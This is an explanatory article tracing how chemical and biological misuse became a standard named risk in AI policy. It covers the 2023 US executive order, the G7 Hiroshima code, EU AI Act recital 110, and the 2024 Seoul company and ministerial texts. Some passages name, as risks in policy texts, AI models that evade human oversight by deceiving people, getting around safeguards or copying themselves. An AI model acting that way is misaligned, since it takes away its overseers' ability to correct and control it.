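# How Chemical and Biological Misuse Became a Standard Named Risk in International AI Policy: the Seoul Commitments, the EU Code of Practice and National Frameworks

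## What are CBRN risks, and how did AI policy treat them in 2023?

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, a label governments use for weapons and hazardous materials that can kill or injure large numbers of people. Since 2023 the label has also appeared in AI policy, where a CBRN risk is the chance that an AI model helps someone make, obtain or use such a weapon. In 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom treated this as one of the leading dangers of the most capable models. Over the next two years similar wording appeared in a G7 code of conduct, the agreements from a summit in Seoul, EU law, China's main AI safety framework and the safety policies of AI companies.

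### The category and its origins

NATO's explainer *Weapons of mass destruction (WMD)* defines the four parts of CBRN by their materials. Chemical substances can stop a person's breathing or damage the nervous system. Biological pathogens cause infection, illness and death. Radiological devices spread radioactive material, and nuclear weapons cause enormous explosions. According to NATO, the older phrase "weapons of mass destruction" implies an intent to cause large-scale harm, while CBRN only identifies the type of substance, whatever its origin. A leak from a chemical plant is therefore a CBRN event even though nobody has used a weapon.

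The four CBRN categories were grouped together before the abbreviation existed. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), a UN commission on conventional armaments resolved in 1948 that weapons of mass destruction should include atomic weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Military planners spoke of "ABC" weapons (atomic, biological, chemical) in the 1940s and 1950s and later of "NBC". The R was added in the 1990s amid fear of "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

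States then adopted many rules to control these weapons. *Effective and Comprehensive CBRN Security Risk Management in the 21st Century* (Novossiolova and Martellini, 2021) sorts the rules into disarmament and non-proliferation treaties, counterterrorism instruments, and export and import controls. The main treaties are the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Each forbids its members to help others develop the weapons it covers.

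Those treaties mostly cover what states do, but terrorism raised concern about individuals and small groups as well. In December 2001, EU ministers raised the danger that non-state actors could acquire weapons of mass destruction, and the EU's 2003 security strategy listed the spread of these weapons among the main threats to Europe. In 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control its trade so that non-state actors cannot acquire them.

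Officials were also worried about access to CBRN knowledge well before people could ask chatbots for help. In its 2019 report on terrorism, which Novossiolova and Martellini cite, the EU police agency Europol judged that it had become easier to learn how to use CBRN weapons, and that dual-use equipment (which has both peaceful and harmful uses) was easy to get. However, Europol had little evidence of actual attacks. It counted three incidents with CBRN materials in EU countries in 2018, and its next report listed no terrorist incidents with them in 2019, although people continued to share instructions in closed online forums.

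### Why the four parts differ

An attacker would face very different obstacles with each part of CBRN, and this affects how much an AI model could matter.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest CBRN weapons to build. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a builder needs fissile material and specialised equipment, both very hard to obtain, and a great deal of expertise, much of it secret. OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A company therefore has trouble testing how much its model would help someone build one.

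A radiological device does not require a nuclear explosion, so building one takes far less skill than building a nuclear weapon. The main obstacle is obtaining radioactive material, which governments license and guard.

Chemical and biological weapons are more closely tied to ordinary science and industry than nuclear weapons are. Many toxic chemicals have legitimate uses, and researchers handle dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments. Much of the relevant knowledge is public, though applying it still takes practical skill. Some pathogens also spread from person to person, so the harm from a biological attack can extend beyond the place of release.

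A language model mainly supplies information and advice, so it can help an attacker who lacks knowledge more than one who lacks fissile material. OpenAI therefore builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and it prioritizes biological tests because a biological attack could be the most severe. However, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

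The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that general-purpose models can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but it also found substantial uncertainty about how much this help raises the real-world risk, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Frontier AI, misuse, uplift and thresholds

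Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. Policymakers concentrate on frontier models because new and poorly understood abilities tend to appear in them first.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. It differs from an accident and from loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. CBRN risk in AI policy mostly means misuse, although OpenAI's definition also covers accidents.

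Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI model than with other available means. A model that only repeats information found in any library may produce alarming text but give no uplift. Measured uplift depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. If a developer instead compared each new model with the previous year's, each increase might look small even as the total uplift kept growing.

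A threshold is a level of capability or risk beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, or its developer may not continue developing it or release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sorts models into three tiers of CBRN capability. A Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts a little help. A Tier 2 model can give novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process for a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention. None of the tier descriptions mentions nuclear or radiological weapons, even though the heading is CBRN.

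OpenAI cannot check a model's abilities by watching novices build weapons, so it uses substitute tests that can help rule out that a model has reached a tier. A high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company also consults specialists and has experts probe the model for dangerous behaviour. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, so a model can get the stricter safeguards without anyone having shown that it is dangerous.

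When a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI assesses the risk that would remain after its safeguards. If that risk is above the level the company itself considers acceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk.

A safety framework is a document that combines such tests, thresholds and responses. AI companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Some frameworks now also serve a legal purpose. OpenAI (2026) presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an account of how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

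OpenAI also has an older framework for the most serious risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting this framework, so these rules may change.

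### Mentioning a risk, assessing it, and acting on the result

Two policy texts can both contain the words "biological weapons" and have very different effects. A text can do three things with a risk:

- **Mention it.** The text names the harm as a matter of concern. Nobody has to do anything in particular about it.
- **Require an assessment.** Somebody must find out how large the risk is, for example by testing a model before release. The duty may fall on a company or on a government department.
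- **Attach consequences.** The result of the assessment decides what happens next. A developer may have to add safeguards, delay a release or stop development.

A requirement only to assess a model's risks can still be useful, since it gives officials information they would otherwise lack. But a company can meet the requirement in full, learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway.

A policy's legal force is separate from how much it demands. A government can issue a binding order that only requires reports, while a company can voluntarily promise to withhold a dangerous model. The promise commits to more, but the company can rewrite it.

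### The American and British positions at the end of 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three months after leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) named CBRN weapons in its definition of the models it was meant to cover, which it called "dual-use foundation models". These were large, broadly capable models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The first example of such a task was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear (CBRN) weapons". The others were enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the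 dangerous abilities.

Biden directed the Commerce Department to require companies that were developing or intended to develop such models to report their training plans, security measures and red-team test results to the government. In red-team tests, testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until federal guidance on testing was ready, the reports had to cover any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. This requirement was narrower than the definition because it named biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and it applied only to tests that a company had already chosen to run.

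The reporting thresholds also reflected the focus on biology. Reporting initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic sequences.

The government itself had to do much of the assessment. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and then had to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models produced outputs that could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The Defense Department had to commission the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risks.

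Biden's order also told officials to write a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and similar molecules. Federal agencies that fund life-science research were to require grantees, as a condition of funding, to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. The order set no comparable condition for AI models. A company had to report a worrying test result, but the order did not stop it from releasing the model.

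President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

The UK took a diplomatic approach, hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed a declaration there, and the UK government (2023) highlighted that both the United States and China attended. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) distinguishes intentional misuse of frontier AI from unintended problems of control. The countries were especially concerned about such risks in "cybersecurity and biotechnology".

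The declaration goes no further on CBRN. It does not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear harm, or weapons of any kind. The countries encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The declaration does not require companies to test their models or specify what should follow from a test result.

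By the end of 2023, the United States had specific language on CBRN weapons and a partial system of assessment. The agreement that included China only mentioned the risk, with the single word "biotechnology".

### The main texts from October 2023 to 2026

- **30 October 2023:** The G7 countries publish the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI.
- **21 May 2024:** AI companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, the Company Commitments for short.
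- **22 May 2024:** Twenty-seven countries and the EU agree the Seoul Ministerial Statement.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** A Chinese standards committee publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, with a second version a year later.
- **10 July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act.
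- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products.

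## How did a G7 list of AI risks enter EU law?

EU negotiators took the AI Act's CBRN wording from the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The G7 had taken much of its wording from promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The CBRN wording was in the EU's negotiating draft by 6 December 2023, more than five months before the Seoul summit. It appears in recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, and none of the Act's articles repeats it.

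### From the White House to the G7

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that eight more companies had joined in September.

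The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), cover only generative models more powerful overall than any company had released by then. The companies promised to red-team each major new model, using both their own staff and outsiders, and to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk. The first was "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as lower barriers to making or obtaining weapons, but the list did not include nuclear risks.

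In the same document, the Biden administration promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The G7 already had a working group that could write one, the Hiroshima AI Process, which its leaders had set up at their May 2023 summit, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct*.

The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for developers. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, partly through internal and independent external testing. In designing those tests, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", and the code then lists seven risks.

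The first five items on the G7 list match the five White House items, in the same order and often in the same words. The G7 copied word for word a remark that cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Its additions include nuclear risks and a reference to "non-state actors". The G7 did not explain why it added nuclear risks, but Biden's executive order, signed the same day, also named all four CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

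### What the EU kept and cut

The recital's official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, first describes systemic risks broadly, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health, democratic processes and security. It then lists more specific risks that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to". The list includes all seven G7 items, in the G7's order.

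| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110, adopted 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | Not a separate item | Not a separate item | Added at the head of the list |
| CBRN | Biological, chemical and radiological only | All four, "including for non-state actors" | All four, without the words on non-state actors |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting weaknesses, with a remark on defensive uses | Same, with the remark | Same, without the remark |
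| Tool use | Control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure, under the heading of health and safety | Keeps both examples; health and safety move to the recital's opening |
| Self-copying | Models that "self-replicate" | Adds models that train other models | Same as the G7 |
| Harm to society | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of law, including on privacy and data protection | Keeps bias and discrimination, cuts breaches of law |
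| Democracy and rights | Not on the list | Disinformation and harm to privacy | Same, in a different word order |
| Chain reactions | Not on the list | One event that affects a whole city or community | Same as the G7 |

The first item on the list, which the EU added, separates intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control". The Bletchley Declaration had made the same distinction in early November 2023, which may be why the recital refers to international "approaches" in the plural.

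The recital shortens the G7's CBRN item slightly. The G7 wrote of lower barriers to entry, "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The recital omits "non-state actors, for", leaving "including for weapons development". The G7's wording draws attention to terrorists and other private groups, while the EU's covers anyone and makes weapons development an example of what AI might make easier. The EU's wording still covers terrorists, so the cut probably makes little practical difference.

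The G7 asked developers to look for these risks when they tested their systems. EU drafters made a larger change when they turned that request into a statement about what international bodies considered important. The recital therefore mentions CBRN risks without requiring developers to assess them, and any duty to do so has to come from elsewhere in the Act.

### The missing comma

The White House text lists four activities, "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code leaves out the comma after "design", so the phrase reads "design acquisition, or use", which would literally mean acquiring designs. Recital 110 has the same phrase, also without the comma.

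The comma therefore disappeared between July and October 2023. This suggests that the EU's drafters worked from the G7 text, or from another document with the same error, rather than directly from the American one.

A single shared comma would be weak evidence, because two typists can make the same slip. But the G7 code and the recital also both include an item on chain reactions, which the White House text lacks, and both contain the odd phrase "an entire domain activity", presumably meaning a domain of activity. They also list the seven items in the same order. Together, these similarities leave little doubt that the EU's list came from the G7's.

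Later editors left the error "design acquisition" in place. They changed "devote attention", which the December 2023 draft shared with the G7 code, to "pay attention" in the final recital, and removed a stray word from the same sentence. They also left an error that the EU had introduced in the cyber item, which refers to "the ways in vulnerability discovery" where the G7 had "the ways in which".

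The comma does not show whether anyone in Brussels examined the evidence on CBRN risks before using the passage, because an official could have produced the same sentence either way. The recital acknowledges the borrowing by attributing the list to international approaches. The EU also takes part in the G7, so its officials may have helped to write the original.

### When the passage entered the Act

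The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly according to its use, with strict rules for high-risk uses. Suppliers of pre-trained models were only expected to cooperate with the companies that built products from them (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT.

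Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build, to reduce foreseeable risks. It listed risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but did not list weapons as a concern.

The G7's work then entered the negotiations as an alternative to binding rules. In November 2023, Italy, France and Germany opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and a separate tier for the most powerful ones in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without sanctions, and said the codes could follow the principles from the Hiroshima process. The Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk.

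By 28 November, much of the eventual structure was in place. A compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) includes a category of models with systemic risk and a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. (A trilogue is a negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission.) It also uses the phrase "international approaches" in a duty on companies to help the Commission with codes of practice. It does not list CBRN or other specific dangers, but many of the recitals were still unwritten, so the passage may already have been drafted elsewhere.

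The list appears in a leaked draft of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), under the heading "Clarifying recital – systemic risk". The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. that day. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose AI within the first 22 hours. They reached a deal on the whole Act on 8 December.

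There is no clear record of who proposed the passage. The leaked draft credits Parliament with a recital on summaries of training data but gives no author for the one on systemic risk. It marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had written at least one earlier version. Kutterer describes the deal as guided by the Commission and by proposals from Spain, which then held the Council presidency.

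The Commission and the Spanish presidency remain the most likely sources of the passage. A later draft, in Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), labels it "Text Origin: GSC", meaning the General Secretariat of the Council. But this label does not reliably show who thought of a passage, because the recital on training data also has it, and the December draft credited that recital to Parliament.

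Officials aligned the recitals with the agreed articles in January 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). Parliament adopted the text on 13 March (Council of the European Union, note), and the Council approved it on 21 May 2024 (Springlex 2024, reproducing the Act's preamble). Companies made their commitments in Seoul that same day, so the Seoul texts cannot be the source of the EU's list.

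### How the Act turns a mention into a duty

Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret a law's articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The effect of recital 110 therefore depends on the articles it helps to interpret. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces their text.

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model and sell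 the results.

CBRN misuse fits most of this definition easily. A biological attack would harm public health and security, and a dangerous ability in a model can pass into many of the products built on it. It is harder to show that the risk is "specific" to the most advanced models. Kutterer pointed out that OpenAI had listed weapons proliferation among the risks of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, but that developers had already seen most of the listed risks in smaller models. On a strict reading, such a risk might not qualify as specific. That reading is difficult to defend, however, because Recital 110 includes CBRN in its account of systemic risks.

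Article 51 determines which models the stricter rules cover. A model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers with decimal points.

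This threshold was a political compromise. Parliament had wanted a lower one and the Council had wanted 10²⁶, according to the Council of the European Union. The Commission must adjust the threshold as technology changes. A company whose model crosses it has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

The calculation does not measure whether a model can help anyone build a weapon. A smaller model with detailed knowledge of pathogens may stay below the threshold, even though a very large model with little knowledge of biology crosses it. Biden's executive order had partly addressed this problem with a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU has no equivalent automatic threshold, but the Commission can consider whether a model handles biological sequences when deciding whether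 to designate it individually. This criterion was already in the December draft.

Article 55 sets out what the provider of such a model must do:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

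The second duty, which requires the company to assess systemic risks, is the important one for CBRN. Lawmakers gave examples of these risks in recital 110.

Article 56(1) provides another route by instructing the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". In the Council's text of 28 November, this phrase was part of a duty on companies, but a week later it applied to the AI Office. The words "international approaches" also introduce the list in recital 110. Whoever wrote a code of practice therefore had a reason to consider CBRN, but taking international approaches into account did not require adopting them.

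Until the EU has a formal technical standard, a company may rely on such a code to show that it meets its duties. A company that does not follow an approved code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

No article in the Act as adopted in 2024 names chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The closest wording outside the recital is in two annexes. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the designation criteria. Annex II lists trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials among the crimes for which police may use live facial recognition, which is unrelated to what a model can teach its users.

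A company that ignored CBRN risks would therefore not break any rule that mentions these weapons. But it would have to argue that a danger lawmakers named in recital 110 was not a systemic risk of its model, or that the company had already dealt with the danger adequately.

### A category left open

Critics object that the Act leaves too much of this to interpretation. Kutterer calls the definitions tautological because they define systemic risks as those specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as whatever the most advanced models can do. She expected the ambiguity to encourage companies to challenge the classification of their models.

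Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The compute threshold and the duties that follow from it do not specify which dangers the law is meant to prevent. The Act leaves that to codes of practice and technical standards, which developers help to write. Carey worries that developers will favour risks they can measure with technical tests. As evidence, Carey points to a draft of the EU code that moved risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to a list of risks for companies to consider.

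A working group in the European Parliament had a similar concern. After the Commission presented the first draft of the code in November 2024, the group asked for a clearer method for dealing with systemic risk, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

The main argument for an open category is that a more fixed approach had just failed. The 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, and ChatGPT disrupted that plan before the law was finished. Kutterer sees the systemic-risk tier as an attempt to keep pace with the technology and does not think it abandons the Act's risk-based approach. If the dangers were listed in an article of the Act, adding a new one would require another law, whereas the AI Office can have a code of practice revised much sooner.

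One of Carey's own examples also supports flexibility. To protect fish stocks, the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the policy, because catching the largest fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring. Carey uses the case to show how law can incorporate scientific knowledge that later changes. A fixed list of AI dangers could go out of date in the same way.

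For CBRN, the criticism is only partly right. Recital 110 identifies the danger clearly enough that a company can hardly claim to be surprised by it. But it does not specify how much help from a model is too much, or how likely an attack must be before a company has to act. It also lists CBRN in the same sentence as bias, disinformation and harm to privacy, without giving it priority. The Code of Practice gave it priority in July 2025 by making CBRN one of four risks that every signatory of its safety chapter must assess.

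## What did governments and companies agree at the 2024 Seoul summit?

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced two agreements on severe AI risks. On the first day, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model that crossed them. Their text does not name any weapon. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a statement that names chemical and biological weapons but does not commit them to stopping any model.

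People often conflate what governments agreed with what companies agreed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, did so in a summary for its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, describing 27 countries and 16 companies as having "committed to setting risk thresholds".

| | Company Commitments, 21 May | Ministerial Statement, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
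| Who agreed | 16 companies, and 20 by February 2025 | 27 countries and the EU |
| Harms named | None, only "severe risks" | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight |
| Who sets thresholds | Each company, with outside input | Governments, together with companies, researchers and civil society |
| What happens at a threshold | The company follows its own procedure and may have to stop | Not specified |
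| Due before the next summit | A published safety framework | Proposals for shared thresholds, as an "ambition" |

The leaders of ten countries and the EU also agreed on a third text, the Seoul Declaration, on 21 May. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it. The leaders took note of the Company Commitments and supported putting the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct into practice, but they did not mention weapons in the declaration.

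### What the companies promised

The Company Commitments are voluntary. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight commitments, with most of the substance in the first four. Each company agreed to show how it had met the commitments by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France.

Under **Commitment I**, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, they should also consider test results from independent evaluators and governments.

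Under **Commitment II**, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. It then checks whether a model has crossed them, or how close it is. The company should set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

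**Commitment III** is about safeguards. The company explains how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy.)

Under **Commitment IV**, the company sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

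Commitment IV goes further than President Biden's executive order, which only required companies to report, because it can require them to stop. However, it relies on the thresholds that companies set for themselves under commitment II, so a company that sets its threshold very high may never have to stop. The company also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. The companies added that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they did not say who should be able to make that assessment.

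The other four commitments cover continued investment in safety, internal responsibility and openness. A company may keep details private if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share those details with trusted actors such as its home government. The exception for risk is sensible for weapons, since a full account of what a model got right about a pathogen could help an attacker, but it also means outsiders may be unable to check the most important tests.

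The companies did not define "severe risks". Chemical and biological weapons are an obvious candidate, but the text does not require signatories to choose them. The signatories did not all emphasise the same dangers. In the UK government press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere welcomed the industry's growing attention to "the most pressing concerns" and gave disinformation, data security, bias and human oversight as examples.

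### An indirect link to the weapons treaties

One sentence in commitment II points towards weapons by stating that a company's thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". A footnote defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters.

The companies did not list the agreements they had in mind. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention are likely candidates, because ministers at the same summit named both the next day as relevant international law. If a company set a threshold that allowed a model to give terrorists substantial help with nerve agents, that threshold would be hard to reconcile with its home government's treaty duty not to help others develop such weapons. This link is an inference from the two texts, and "relevant international agreements"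 could equally include human rights treaties.

On this reading, the clause reaches further than the Ministerial Statement. It would apply to a Chinese company because China has joined both conventions, even though China did not sign the statement. It would also cover nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty is an international agreement too.

The clause is still a weak constraint. The treaties bind states and were not written with chatbots in mind, so they don't specify how much technical help from a model is too much. The companies also wrote that thresholds "should" align with the agreements, whereas they introduced the commitments themselves with "will". A company could meet this part of commitment II by adding a sentence to its safety framework saying that its thresholds are consistent with international law.

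### What the ministers said about weapons

Paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognises that a model could pose severe risks if it can "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Several parts of this wording matter:

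- **"Meaningfully assist"** suggests uplift, or help beyond what other sources give. The G7 had used a different test, whether models lowered "barriers to entry". The ministers did not define "meaningfully", so the phrase is at most a rough threshold.
- **"Non-state actors"** limits the concern to terrorists, criminals and other private groups, unlike the EU's recital 110. Help for a government's weapons programme falls outside the ministers' example.
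- **The four stages**, from development to use, mean that a model need not help with the whole process. Help with acquiring an ingredient could be enough.
- **"Without appropriate mitigations"**, from the sentence before, means that ministers had in mind what a model could do if nobody had added safeguards. Biden's order had defined dangerous models in a similar way.

The ministers then stressed that it was important to follow existing international law. Their examples were UN Security Council Resolution 1540, human rights law and the two conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons. The resolution is especially relevant because, like this part of their statement, it deals with non-state actors. The ministers added the words "in accordance with each state's obligations", so they did not take on any new treaty duties.

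Paragraph 1.4 describes a different danger, a model that evades human oversight, which it could do by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The ministers were concerned with a model's "capability or propensity" to do these things, meaning what it can do and what it tends to do. For weapons they mentioned only capability, since the intention to cause harm comes from the user.

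The ministers cited existing law in the paragraph on weapons, but in the paragraph on oversight they stressed the need for "further empirical data" on the risks from models with advanced agentic capabilities, which can carry out long tasks on their own. Countries had agreed for decades that private groups should not have chemical or biological weapons, so the ministers needed evidence only on whether AI models could help make them, not on whether such help would be bad. Elsewhere in the statement they called for more data on "certain risks", without specifying which ones.

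### The missing harms

Paragraph 1.3 covers chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones. The statement also does not list cyberattack as a severe risk. It mentions "malicious adversarial attacks" only as something a model's safeguards should withstand.

The omissions are surprising because all seven G7 countries signed the statement, and the G7's code had listed all four CBRN risks and offensive cyber capabilities seven months earlier. The UK, which co-hosted the summit, was also working on the cyber risk. Its AI Safety Institute had just released a post on its tests of models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, according to *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published soon after the summit.

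The ministers did not explain their choice. They may have left out nuclear and radiological attacks because these depend on scarce materials, which makes advice from a model matter less. That would not explain why they left out cyberattacks, where advice and code can be most of what an attacker needs. The 27 governments may have found it easier to agree on weapons that two treaties already ban, but no public evidence shows that this was the reason.

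The ministers wrote that the two kinds of capability "could" pose severe risks, but did not present the two as a complete list. A government could also consider cyberattacks or help with nuclear weapons a severe risk without contradicting the statement.

### Who signed

The first 16 companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Most are American. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral is French, Naver and Samsung are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu is Chinese.

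Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The last two are Chinese, which raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had not joined.

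The countries that signed the Ministerial Statement were Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

China did not sign, although it had joined the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* noted that China took part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", but did not explain why China did not sign. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreement.

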